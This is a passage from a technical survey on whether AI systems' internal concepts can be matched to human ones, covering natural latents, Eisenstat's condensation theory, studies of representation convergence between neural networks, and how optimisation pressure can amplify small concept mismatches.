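Whether the theorem is useful depends on the size of its constant, C. It guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits only if the stochastic latent's error is below 0.00006 bits when C is 1,771, 0.001 bits when C is 96, and 0.05 bits when C is 2. The current bound doesn't help Carol. The bias of her coin has a total error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already has an error of only 3.9 bits.

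### Why the errors have to be added together

One contributor disliked that the theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. He would have preferred to hold the mediation error at the stochastic latent's level and then bound the redundancy errors. Another reader posted a counterexample that the AI model Claude Opus 5 had produced, and the contributor accepted it.

The counterexample uses the same kind of coin flips, here disagreeing 11% of the time. The latent is a copy of X1 one time in 1,000 and blank otherwise. It explains a thousandth of the agreement, so its mediation error is 0.4995 bits, and its total redundancy error is only 0.0005 bits. A constant has a slightly higher mediation error, 0.5 bits, so the stricter rule excludes it. Every other deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, a thousand times that of the noisy latent. Making the copies rarer increases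 this ratio without limit.

A stochastic latent can explain any fraction of the agreement by being informative only some of the time, at random, but a deterministic latent of two coin flips can take only a few forms. If the rule allowed 0.0005 bits of extra mediation error, the constant latent would qualify and the problem would disappear. The failure is so narrow that it hardly counts against translation through Γ, unless one error must be matched exactly.

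### Whether a trained system would use the deterministic latent

The 2026 theorem shows that a deterministic latent exists, not that a mind would form it. A mind might not, because in the coin-flip example the best stochastic latent has little more than half the error of any deterministic one, and a system under pressure to reduce these errors would keep the noise. It is unknown whether training applies such pressure. A neural network's internal values are usually fixed functions of its input, but that input contains much besides X1 and X2, and the rest can act as noise relative to those two observables.

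People can read Γ off a system's latents even if the system doesn't use Γ, provided that the errors are small. Whether the system uses Γ matters more when it acts. In the coin-flip example, both flips match but the latent has the opposite value in about 4.5% of draws. An AI that acted on its own latent would get those draws wrong, and a translation that reported only Γ wouldn't show why.

Two good deterministic latents can also differ in rare cases, as the constant and the received message do in the example of the broken cable. The new theorem offers some help. Under Bob's probabilities, the total error is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits for the constant and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits for the received message, so the constant is worse by a factor of nearly 10,000. This is more than either 96 or 1,771, so the constant can't be the latent that the theorem guarantees. If Bob always chose the latent with the smallest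 total error, he would choose the received message and keep the concept he needs if the cable turns out to work.

But he could make that choice only if his one-in-a-quadrillion estimate for a working cable were meaningful, and no one could realistically collect enough data to check it. The advantage also depends on the length of the message. For a message of 1,000 bits instead of a million, the constant's error is only about nine times the received message's, and the constant would satisfy the theorem even with the improved factor of 96.

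## Matching many concepts at once with condensation, 2025 to 2026

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem compares one latent of Alice's with one of Bob's, but an ontology contains many concepts, and they overlap. Someone looking at a garden uses "tree", "branch" and "autumn" together. Alice may treat bare twigs as a fact about the tree, while Bob treats them as a fact about the season. Neither has lost any information, but her "tree" doesn't match his. Comparing their ontologies requires looking at all the latents together and tracking what each is about.

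Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, matches many concepts at once. Abram Demski's review of it, *Condensation* (2025), describes an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to carry as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population growth both need differential equations, the equations should have their own notebook with both tags. Otherwise, the clerk would have to carry them twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Ordinary data compression, by contrast, mixes all the information together, as *Condensation and Relevance* points out, so the clerk would have to unpack the whole library to answer one question.

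### Scoring a set of concepts

In Eisenstat's theory, a *latent variable model* gives each latent a *scope*, the set of observables that it helps to explain. It must be possible to reconstruct every observable from the latents whose scopes include it. For a question about a set J of observables, the *conditioned score* adds up the information in every latent whose scope overlaps J:

score(J) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents with broader scopes than A)

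Here Y_A is the latent with scope A, and a broader scope contains all of A and more. Conditioning on the broader latents avoids counting the same information twice. The score can't be lower than H(X_J), the information in the observables, and a model that reaches this minimum for every J is a *perfect condensation*.

Jan Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation* (2026). A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. If the topic is animals, each of three words is "cat" or "dog", and if it is tools, each is "hammer" or "saw". The four possible words fall into two clusters, and the topic is the information the three chosen words share. The table shows the score in bits for several models. Its last row adds a model that predicts each word from the ones before it.

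| Model | Word 3 only | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic has all three words as its scope | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| No topic, each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic has only words 2 and 3 as its scope | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Each word predicted from earlier words | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The next-word predictor is as compact as possible overall, but finding out word 3 requires reading everything. The model in the fourth row has the right concept but stores it in the wrong place, so it repeats the topic whenever a question includes word 1 and another word.

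The excess over the minimum comes from any uncertainty about the consulted latents that remains once the observables in J are known, and from any dependence between latents that the broader ones don't explain. These two sources correspond closely to the redundancy and mediation errors of a natural latent.

Less tidy data give small excesses. Suppose 36 points on a page form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. In a good model, the scope of each cluster's centre covers the points in that cluster, the scope of each group's centre covers the points in both its clusters, and the scope of the shared shape covers all 36 points. The remaining scatter belongs to single points. This model isn't perfect, because one point locates its cluster's centre only roughly.

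### What two perfect models share

A model is a perfect condensation if any one observable in a latent's scope determines that latent, and latents depend on each other only through broader ones. Theorem 5.15 in Eisenstat's paper covers the case where two people, Alice and Bob, each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. It shows that for any scope A, Alice's latent with that scope and all her broader latents together exactly determine Bob's latent with that scope and all his broader latents, and vice versa.

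The theorem matches bundles of latents, but the individual latents inside them can be very different. In the three-word example, suppose both agents have the topic as a latent and record each word as number 1 or 2 on that topic's list. Alice lists the tools as "hammer, saw" and Bob lists them as "saw, hammer", but they list the animals in the same order. Both models are perfect, yet Alice's "number 1" and Bob's "number 1" refer to the same word only half the time. Someone who knows the topic can always convert Alice's number into Bob's, but someone who doesn't can infer nothing about his number from hers. So even when neither model has any error, translating concepts one by one can fail where translating them with their context succeeds.

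Many sets of observables have no perfect condensation. Let X1 and X2 be two fair coin flips, and let X3 record whether they differ. Any two are independent, so you can't compute the same varying quantity from each one alone. Storing all three separately takes three bits, though they contain only two bits of information, and giving any latent a broader scope means some narrower question takes more bits to answer. According to *Condensation*, some cases don't allow even an approximately perfect model.

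The review also finds the rules of the information desk hard to justify, except by the results they produce. The table shows how much the results depend on these rules. If visitors asked about only one word at a time, storing each word whole would take the minimum of two bits, and nobody would need the concept of a topic. The theory also ignores how much work the clerk does after fetching the notebooks.

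### Information that leaks into neighbouring concepts

Suppose 100 words share a topic. Alice gives the topic a scope of all 100, but Bob gives it a scope of words 1 to 99 and stores word 100 in full. Bob's model has no latent as broad as Alice's topic, so the corresponding bundle in his model is empty and a full bit of uncertainty remains, even though he clearly has the concept with a slightly narrower scope.

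Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper deals with such cases by allowing Alice to include latents with nearby scopes. Let R be one of her latents, and choose two sets of observables, J1 and J2. Let B1 be all Bob's latents whose scopes overlap J1, let B2 be those whose scopes overlap J2, and let D be the latents that are in both. With two sets, the theorem amounts to

H(R|D) ≤ H(R|X_J1) + H(R|X_J2) + I(B1;B2|D)

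The same inequality underlies the single-latent theorem, with D here in place of the pipe. B1 is enough to reconstruct the observables in J1, so it contains at least as much information about R as they do, and the same holds for B2 and J2. Adding a third set removes more latents from D and adds another term of each kind to the bound.

The first two terms measure how well each set of observables determines Alice's latent. The last measures any violation of independence, which is the information the two groups of Bob's latents still share once their common members are known. In the example, let J1 be word 1 and J2 be word 2. Either word determines the topic, and Bob's topic is his only latent whose scope includes both words. All three terms are zero, so Bob's topic determines Alice's latent. If Bob had no topic and stored every word whole, D would be empty and could not account for the one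 bit the two words share, so the bound would be one bit.

Alice can choose J1 and J2 to suit her purpose. If they exclude few of Bob's latents, D is large and the error is usually small, but the translation is vague. A small error therefore means little unless D is also small. At the extreme, D contains all of Bob's latents, and the theorem guarantees only that his whole ontology determines her concept.

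### Natural latents within a condensation

A natural latent is a simple case of condensation. Give Λ a scope of both observables, and store each observable separately as well. The score for a question about both is

H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) = H(X1,X2) + H(Λ|X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

If the redundancy and mediation errors are each at most ε bits, the excess is at most 2ε bits. The theorem that two exact natural latents determine each other is then a special case of the theorem about bundles.

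In the other direction, an approximate condensation contains a natural latent for every group of observables, formed by collecting all the latents whose scopes include at least two members of the group. This collection generally satisfies only the weaker kind of redundancy, which means it can be recovered without any one of the observables. The stronger kind also holds if all members of the group share nearly everything that some of them share. For the points in one cluster, the collection is the cluster's centre, its group's centre and the shape, and a single point gives a rough idea of the two centres. The stronger kind fails for points from two clusters, because the collection includes both clusters' centres and no single point reveals both.

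This makes natural latents very numerous. Each of the roughly 69 billion ways to choose two or more of the 36 points has a natural latent of the weaker kind. Many choices give the same one, so the model's seven latents (four cluster centres, two group centres and the shape) combine into only 25 different collections. But with 20 groups of two clusters, 61 latents combine into 5²⁰ collections, or about 95 trillion. These counts support Soares's guess that any definition loose enough to cover everyday objects would admit a great many abstractions. An AI looking for the natural latent that a person means would have far too many to choose from.

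Condensation reduces the problem, because one can match the 61 latents instead of the 95 trillion combinations. The person still has to indicate which latents they mean, and both agents have to divide the world into the same observables. *Elementary Condensation* shows how much this division matters. Kirchner treated each position in a passage as an observable and looked for features of language models that would save bits by recording what the positions share. He found some in the opening words of children's stories, including one for "once upon a time there was a", but practically none in random twelve-token windows from the web (tokens are words or pieces of words). A random window can start anywhere in a sentence, so "the third position" has no consistent role, and he doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. He suggests trying grammatical units such as noun phrases instead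 of positions.

### Conditions for a one-to-one match

Eisenstat has since proposed conditions, which he calls *almost perfect condensation*, that would make the approximate theorem easier to interpret. They involve a limit N on the number of latents, a number of observables k, and an error ε:

1. There are at most N latents.
2. Any set that includes more than k of the observables in a latent's scope determines the latent to within ε bits.
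3. Take any two groups of latents, each of which includes every latent broader than any of its members. Once the latents common to both groups are known, the groups share at most ε bits.

Under the second condition, Alice can leave one of Bob's latents out of D if her latent has more than k observables outside the scope of his. Those observables are enough to determine her latent, and his plays no part in reconstructing them. If she needs m such steps, the total error is at most (2m − 1)ε. With ε at 0.01 bits, this bound is 0.09 bits for five steps but nearly two bits for 100, which is why the first condition limits the number of latents.

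A model is *well-separated* if, for any two latents about more than one observable, at least one has more than k observables in its scope that the other lacks. Eisenstat expects one of three results:

- If both models are well-separated, Alice's latents and Bob's match one to one.
- If only Alice's is, Bob's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one of hers.
- If neither is, a small set of Bob's latents determines each of Alice's, and vice versa.

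He hasn't yet published full statements or proofs of these. Another researcher worked through two cases in a version based on program length and thought the one-to-one match might need a further assumption.

Eisenstat's example uses biased dice. Suppose someone rolls each pair of five dice together 300 times and records only the totals. Each die affects 1,200 of the 3,000 totals. Any two dice share 300 of these, so each affects 900 that the other doesn't. If fewer than 900 totals are always enough to work out a die's bias, the model is well-separated. But the dice must come in a limited number of distinct kinds, because a bias that can take any value leaves too much uncertainty, as in the example of Carol's coin.

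A tree and its branches are a harder case. In one hypothetical picture, a tree covers 1,000 pixels and one branch covers 200 of them. If 500 pixels are enough to work out the tree's rough shape, Alice can use the 800 outside the branch and translate "tree" without Bob's latent for the branch. If she needs 900, she can't exclude the branch. Many everyday concepts probably overlap this much with their parts.

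Counting pixels is also crude, because 500 neighbouring pixels give less information about a tree than 500 scattered over it. Eisenstat therefore suggests replacing the count with a looser rule for when a sample "almost contains" a scope, such as requiring every point of the scope to be close to some point of the sample.

### A random walk cut at different points

A random walk illustrates the weakest of the three results. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each forward or back with equal probability, and the observables are the positions after each step. Alice's broadest latent is the position after step 500, which divides the walk into two halves. Her next two latents are the positions at the middle of each half, and she keeps halving until each piece is a single step. Bob does the same but makes his first cut at step 400.

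Both models satisfy the independence condition exactly, because once the position at a cut is known, the earlier part of the walk gives no further information about the later part. Neither choice of cuts is more correct, but Alice's broadest latent has no single counterpart among Bob's broad latents, as the table shows.

| Bob's latents known (positions after these steps) | Typical error in guessing Alice's | Uncertainty (bits) |
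|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 400 and 700 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 400, 550 and 700 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 400, 475, 550 and 700 | 4 | 3.1 |

By the last row, only the positions after steps 475 and 550 matter. Eisenstat claims more generally that one can infer a latent in one model with reasonable confidence from the other model's latents at the same level or above, plus those a few levels below. The confidence depends on how many lower levels are included. He asks whether such a few-to-one match is the best possible, and whether it extends to magnets near the temperature where they lose their magnetism, since they have structure at every scale there.

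"Reasonably confident" has to mean confident of the approximate position. Each further level removes only about half a bit of uncertainty about the exact position, so three bits remain even when the typical error has fallen to four. Bob has the exact position after step 500, but it is part of one of his narrowest latents, while the same position is Alice's broadest latent.

### The cost of translating one concept into several

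Suppose a person's concept is "the walker was ahead of the start at the halfway point". Reading it off Bob's broadest latent, the position after step 400, gives the wrong answer on about 15% of walks. Using two latents, the positions after steps 475 and 550, reduces the error to about 6%. Needing two is a small inconvenience for reporting what Bob's model contains, since one can define a new variable as a function of both.

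But one has to find the right latents and the right function. Among 100 latents there are 161,700 possible groups of three, and even with the right group, several functions may do almost equally well. The best estimate of the walker's halfway position gives step 475 twice the weight of step 550, because step 475 is twice as close to the halfway point. A plain average has a typical error of 4.3, compared with 4.1 for the best estimate, yet the two rules disagree about which side of the start the walker was on in about 2% of walks. The choice of function therefore reintroduces the residual non-uniqueness that the theorems were meant to limit.

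This matters more to someone who wants an AI to act on the concept. No single broad variable in Bob's model represents the halfway position, and a goal attached to the nearest variable would refer to a different moment. A goal attached to two latents also needs the function that combines them, and Bob has no reason of his own to use that function. He could add the person's concept to his ontology, but someone would have to specify it first.

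Something similar happens in a real network. Kirchner gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, lists of five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The shared concept was which of 50 words came first. He broke down the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for a set of features with only a few active at once. Its top features each stood for one possible word, such as "the first word is gym", so it had split one concept into many. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, divided the 50 words into coarse overlapping sets and scored better. When only four yes-or-no features are allowed, four coarse divisions give more information about the first word than four single-word features, which are each off 98% of the time.

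These experiments compare ways of extracting concepts from a model, but they don't test whether two good sets of concepts agree. *Elementary Condensation* calls this the biggest gap in the work. Kirchner proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best features match in content and scope.

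## What trained networks show about near-equal models, 2020 to 2026

Kirchner suggests comparing two trainings of the same system, and researchers have often done this with whole networks. Some check whether the networks still give the same answers in unfamiliar situations. Others measure how similarly the networks arrange the same images or sentences internally. Neither method measures the conditional entropy in the theorems, so the results bear on the argument only indirectly.

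### Equal scores and different mistakes

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on photographs held back from training, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also trained 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, from a common starting point. These averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

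A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models on harder images to see whether it matters which model training produces. On heavily pixelated photographs, the models' accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times the standard deviation on ordinary photographs. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on any set of corrupted ones.

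They also used ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs that show familiar objects in varied positions and settings. It covers 113 of ImageNet's categories.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two copies disagree, all of ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Two copies disagree, ImageNet photos in the 113 categories | 24.5% | 9.4% |
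| Two copies disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The labels reflect human categories, so the fall in accuracy shows how much worse the networks' categories match human ones outside the training data. The rise in disagreement shows that the networks also match each other less well. The two changes are connected, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. For ResNet-50, both the error rate and the disagreement rate are about three times as high on ObjectNet as on all of ImageNet. Even so, two ResNet-50s give the same answer on 49% of ObjectNet images. Each is right on only 26%, so they make the same mistake on at least 23%.

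In a more worrying medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared the risk predicted by two of the copies with how often patients had the disease. The results for the two copies were almost identical with the four types of camera used in training, but very different with a fifth. The copies would have seemed interchangeable to anyone who tested them only with the first four.

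These results do not contradict the theorem about natural latents, which assumes that Alice and Bob agree on every probability. The ResNet-50s have equal accuracy but disagree on one ordinary photograph in six. The experiment also measures the networks' answers, not their internal concepts. ObjectNet was designed to be varied throughout, so its disagreement rate shows what happens when unusual cases are common, not how often two networks differ on the rare unusual case in ordinary data.

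### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that networks are becoming more alike inside. They argued that networks trained on different data, including different kinds such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events.

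The similarity measure compares nearest neighbours. Each network turns an image or a caption into a vector, and similar items get vectors that are close together. To compare a vision model with a language model, one starts with a set of captioned images. For each image, one finds the ten other images with the closest vectors in the vision model, does the same for its caption in the language model, and counts how many of the ten match. The score is the average fraction that match, from 0 to 1.

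Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 images, unrelated models would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

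They suggested several causes. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn to place two things close together according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a,b) = log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

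If a dog and a lead each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 4%, they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 2 bits. If a camera and a writer recorded every event without losing anything, the PMI between two events would be the same in pictures and in text, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the text would arrange the events in the same way.

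The argument requires observations to lose no information, even about rare events, but real observations do lose some. Touch doesn't convey colour, and Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two representations can match only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the scores for how closely image and text representations matched.

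The experiments measure average similarity, so two models could score high and still treat a few items very differently. A low score doesn't rule out translation, because a complicated rule might still convert one model's vectors into the other's.

### How much the similarity scores show

The score also depends on how many images there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much larger collection. Suppose the query is a photograph of a particular model of car seen from the side. In a small collection, both networks may pick the only other car. In a large one, they may make reasonable choices that don't match, with the vision network picking a different car in the same pose and the language network picking a caption about the same model of car in another pose.

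The vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama scored 0.135 for agreement on ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 images, and 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. The second test is far stricter, because ten neighbours are the closest 1% of the smaller collection but less than a millionth of the larger one. When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% in every collection, agreement stayed stable. They concluded that image and text models agree about broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not lose agreement as the collection grew.

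This matters for translation because many disputes over a concept fall within a category. Two models can both classify a photograph as a tree but place it near different trees, and they may then classify a sprouting stump differently. It is also unclear which result is the better guide to how people and AI systems compare. A person learns from sight, touch and conversation, and a language model mainly from text, so the comparison between images and text may be the better match. But much of that text describes what people saw and felt.

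Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem: network size can inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, for instance, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the nearest-neighbour agreement remained. They proposed that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about 1,000 aren't very local, so the remaining agreement is the same agreement about broad categories.

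The critics also dispute the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that the scores level off for recent language models, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds the link between performance and similarity only with the nearest-neighbour measure. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), find that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. They also report that vision and language models trained separately can match better than models trained to match. They agree, though, that an image model and a text model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. Poor captions may therefore explain why the trend seemed to stop, but neither side has found close agreement between image and text models.

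### Whether networks are alike because people made their data

Even the broad agreement between networks may come more from people than from the world. People photograph things that interest them, mostly from about eye level, and write about much the same things. Two networks trained on such material could agree because both learned from what people choose to record and how they record it. Huh and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that researchers often try to build systems that think like people and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

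Similarities between networks with different training datasets and designs support the case for convergence. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers used a simple learned link to connect part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of another trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still worked well. The paper also reports that colours have roughly the same arrangement whether it is derived from how often they occur together in images, how words occur together in text, or human perception. Someone who believes in convergence would expect broader data to remove many of the remaining differences.

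But broader data still come from people. Satellite images and medical scans depend on instruments that people designed to measure what they cared about. The experiments with photographs and colours can't separate the structure of the world from the structure of human interests, because both are present in all the data.

The objection is less damaging to translation than it looks. If an AI has human-like concepts because it learned from human data, the concepts still match. But if it learns from something else, such as its own experiments, shared data are no longer a reason to expect its new concepts to match anyone's.

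Two philosophical critiques question what the agreement is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that image and text models share some structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs both when someone sees a horse and when they see a cow on a dark night, it could mean either "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night". Measures of how representations vary together can't determine which. Quine's translators had the same difficulty telling whether a word meant "rabbit" or "rabbit parts". The paper suggests studying how a system uses the representation in a task.

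### A training method that selects matching representations

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, showed that convergence can happen for a reason that Huh and colleagues hadn't considered. They studied deep linear networks, in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a network can compute the same function in infinitely many ways. If one layer doubles some quantity and the next halves it, the output stays the same, but the vectors in between change. Two optimal networks can therefore have representations that don't match, and almost all pairs do.

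The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, chooses among these optima. It adjusts the weights after looking at one small random batch of examples at a time. The effect is roughly the same as minimising

average loss + η × average squared gradient

where η sets the size of the steps and the gradient measures how steeply the loss on one example changes with the weights. Optimal networks with identical outputs can have very different gradients. Ziyin and Chuang proved that once the second term is as small as possible, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, except for a rotation and an overall change of scale. This holds even if the networks have different numbers of layers and receive their inputs in different forms, provided that each form can be converted into the other by a linear rule without loss.

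When networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, receiving a length in centimetres rather than metres does not change how strongly their hidden layers represent it relative to other inputs. But developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which can make the choice of unit matter. If weight decay alone determined which optimum a two-layer network reached, a network that received centimetres would represent the length ten times as strongly as one that received metres. Huh and colleagues mentioned weight decay as a possible source of the preference for simple solutions that would make networks converge.

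Ziyin and Chuang list five other things that break the match:

- Training in infinitely small steps, which lets the starting weights affect the result permanently.
- Giving the two networks transformed versions of the correct answers.
- Getting stuck at a partial solution.
- Data in which each network sees features that the other doesn't.
- An instability that stops training from reaching solutions where the loss changes too steeply.

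The differences in answers and in data seem most relevant to people and AI systems, which learn from different evidence for different purposes. Ziyin and Chuang also cite an experiment in which networks trained on completely unrelated data showed no alignment, which supports the idea that shared data matter.

Ziyin and Chuang's result holds for every input, without rare exceptions, partly because the networks are linear. Two linear functions that agree on enough varied inputs agree everywhere, so such networks can't match on ordinary inputs and differ on strange ones. A network that recognises trees isn't linear in this way. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that real networks match only weakly. Real models score about 0.2 on the measure that corresponds to their definition, where a perfect match scores 1.

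### Small differences in predictions

Nielsen and colleagues tested numerically what happens when two networks' predictions differ slightly, a case that linear networks with the same optimal outputs don't cover. Their construction shuffles the label vectors. As they lengthened these vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the linear similarity of the networks' internal vectors never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

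The same effect also appeared in networks that had not been built to differ. These were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with internal vectors limited to two dimensions. Trucks ended up between cars and ships in one training run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55.

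This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. It is much weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between these two networks was about 1.1, almost as large as their losses. Two dimensions are also very few for ten categories, and the order of the clusters would probably matter less with more dimensions. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

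Nielsen and colleagues' alternative to KL divergence does give a guarantee. If two networks are within ε of each other on this distance, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The two classifiers were about 1.55 apart, so the limit is 6.2, which guarantees nothing because the greatest possible difference is 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the distance would have to be below 0.0005 for the guarantee to be useful. The distance accounts for rare labels, but the guarantee still averages over inputs, so two networks could meet it and still differ greatly on a few unusual images.

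### Recovering the latents approximately

A 2026 theorem compares networks with the latents that generated the data, whereas the other results compare networks with each other. The theorem concerns joint-embedding networks, which learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same scene, such as neighbouring frames of a video. A network could do this trivially by giving every image the same vector. The LeJEPA method prevents this by also requiring the vectors as a whole to follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread in every direction.

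In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) considered a world with several independent latents, each following a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1. Each latent changes a little between views, with correlation ρ between its old and new values. An unknown process, which can be as complicated as a camera filming a room, turns the latents into data. They proved that if a LeJEPA network has as many dimensions as there are latents and meets its objective perfectly, the vectors it produces are the true latents, apart from a rotation or reflection.

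Distortion makes the two views agree less. A linear copy of a latent has a correlation of ρ between views, but a quadratic component has a correlation of only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.73. Training to maximise agreement between views therefore favours the linear copy.

Real training only gets close to the best value. Let δ be the shortfall in agreement between views, and let ε measure how far the vectors are from having equal, independent spread in every direction. After the best rotation or reflection, the average squared error in the recovered latents is at most

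D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / [2ρ(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.9, ε = 0 and δ = 0.018, the error is at most 0.11. Halving δ reduces this limit to about 0.05. If two networks are both within the 0.11 limit, each is close to a rotation of the same latents, so one network's vectors can be rotated to nearly match the other's, with an average squared difference of at most 0.44.

The error therefore grows gradually, whereas in the broken-cable example a slight difference in predictions could separate two latents by a huge number of bits. But the theorem assumes much more about the world. Both networks have to learn about the same bell-shaped latents, and the average covers only situations drawn from that world. Even in that world, the limit of 0.11 alone would allow perfect recovery in 999 cases out of 1,000 and an error of about ten standard deviations in the remaining case.

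Klindt and colleagues proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, only latents with a bell-shaped distribution allow this kind of recovery. In tests with artificial data, recovery was nearly perfect even with 1,024 latents. They also trained networks on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. A linear function of the true joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the networks' vectors when they drew the angles from the assumed distribution, but never more than about half when the pictures came from an arm trying to reach targets.

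The arm and the camera were the same in both cases, and only the choice of situations changed. The second set broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. Translation also worked better in one direction than the other. In the best case with the target-seeking arm, a linear rule recovered about 80% of the variation in each angle from the network's vectors, but the angles explained only half the variation in those vectors. The network had also represented something else, or had represented the angles in a distorted way.

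### Matching networks to human judgments

Researchers can also fit a network's concepts directly to human ones. In a common test, people see pictures of three objects and choose the odd one out, which shows which objects they consider similar. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted a range of models to such choices, using a linear transformation of each model's vectors. Before the fitting, different models' similarity patterns typically correlated at between 0.2 and 0.5. Afterwards, the models were much more alike.

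This is encouraging for translation on familiar objects, but the fitting can also hide differences between the models. Two networks that matched people equally well after the fitting could have been quite different before it, and we couldn't tell from the human choices which would keep matching people on unfamiliar objects. The correlations are averages over many pairs of objects, so they are also weak evidence about rare ones.

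Some newer work looks at individual inputs instead. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) maps many vision and language models into a common space to compare how they represent a single item. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from one model's vector for an image, how much three vision models will agree about that image. The network is trained on ImageNet, then tested without further training on nine other datasets, altered versions of ImageNet, and images with increasing amounts of noise.

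People could use a reliable predictor of this kind to know when to distrust a translation. But the test measures how well predicted agreement correlates with actual agreement within each collection, and that correlation could be high across thousands of images even if the predictor misses the few on which the models disagree most.

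## What happens to a small mismatch when an AI optimises for it

Measures of similarity between networks average over cases sampled without any goal in mind. An AI that acts on a concept instead selects outcomes that score well on its own version of that concept. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly it selects. A pressure of k bits means choosing from the best 1 in 2ᵏ outcomes, so ten bits means the best 1 in 1,024.

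### How fast disagreement can grow

Suppose two versions of a concept disagree with probability d when nobody is selecting. Selection with k bits of pressure keeps a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the outcomes. At worst, every disagreement survives, and the disagreements then make up d/2⁻ᵏ of what is left. So

P(disagreement after selection) ≤ d × 2ᵏ

up to a maximum of 1. Each extra bit can at most double the rate. An AI that draws n outcomes at random and keeps the best one faces a similar limit. It can end up with a disagreement only if at least one of the n is a disagreement, and the chance of that is at most n × d.

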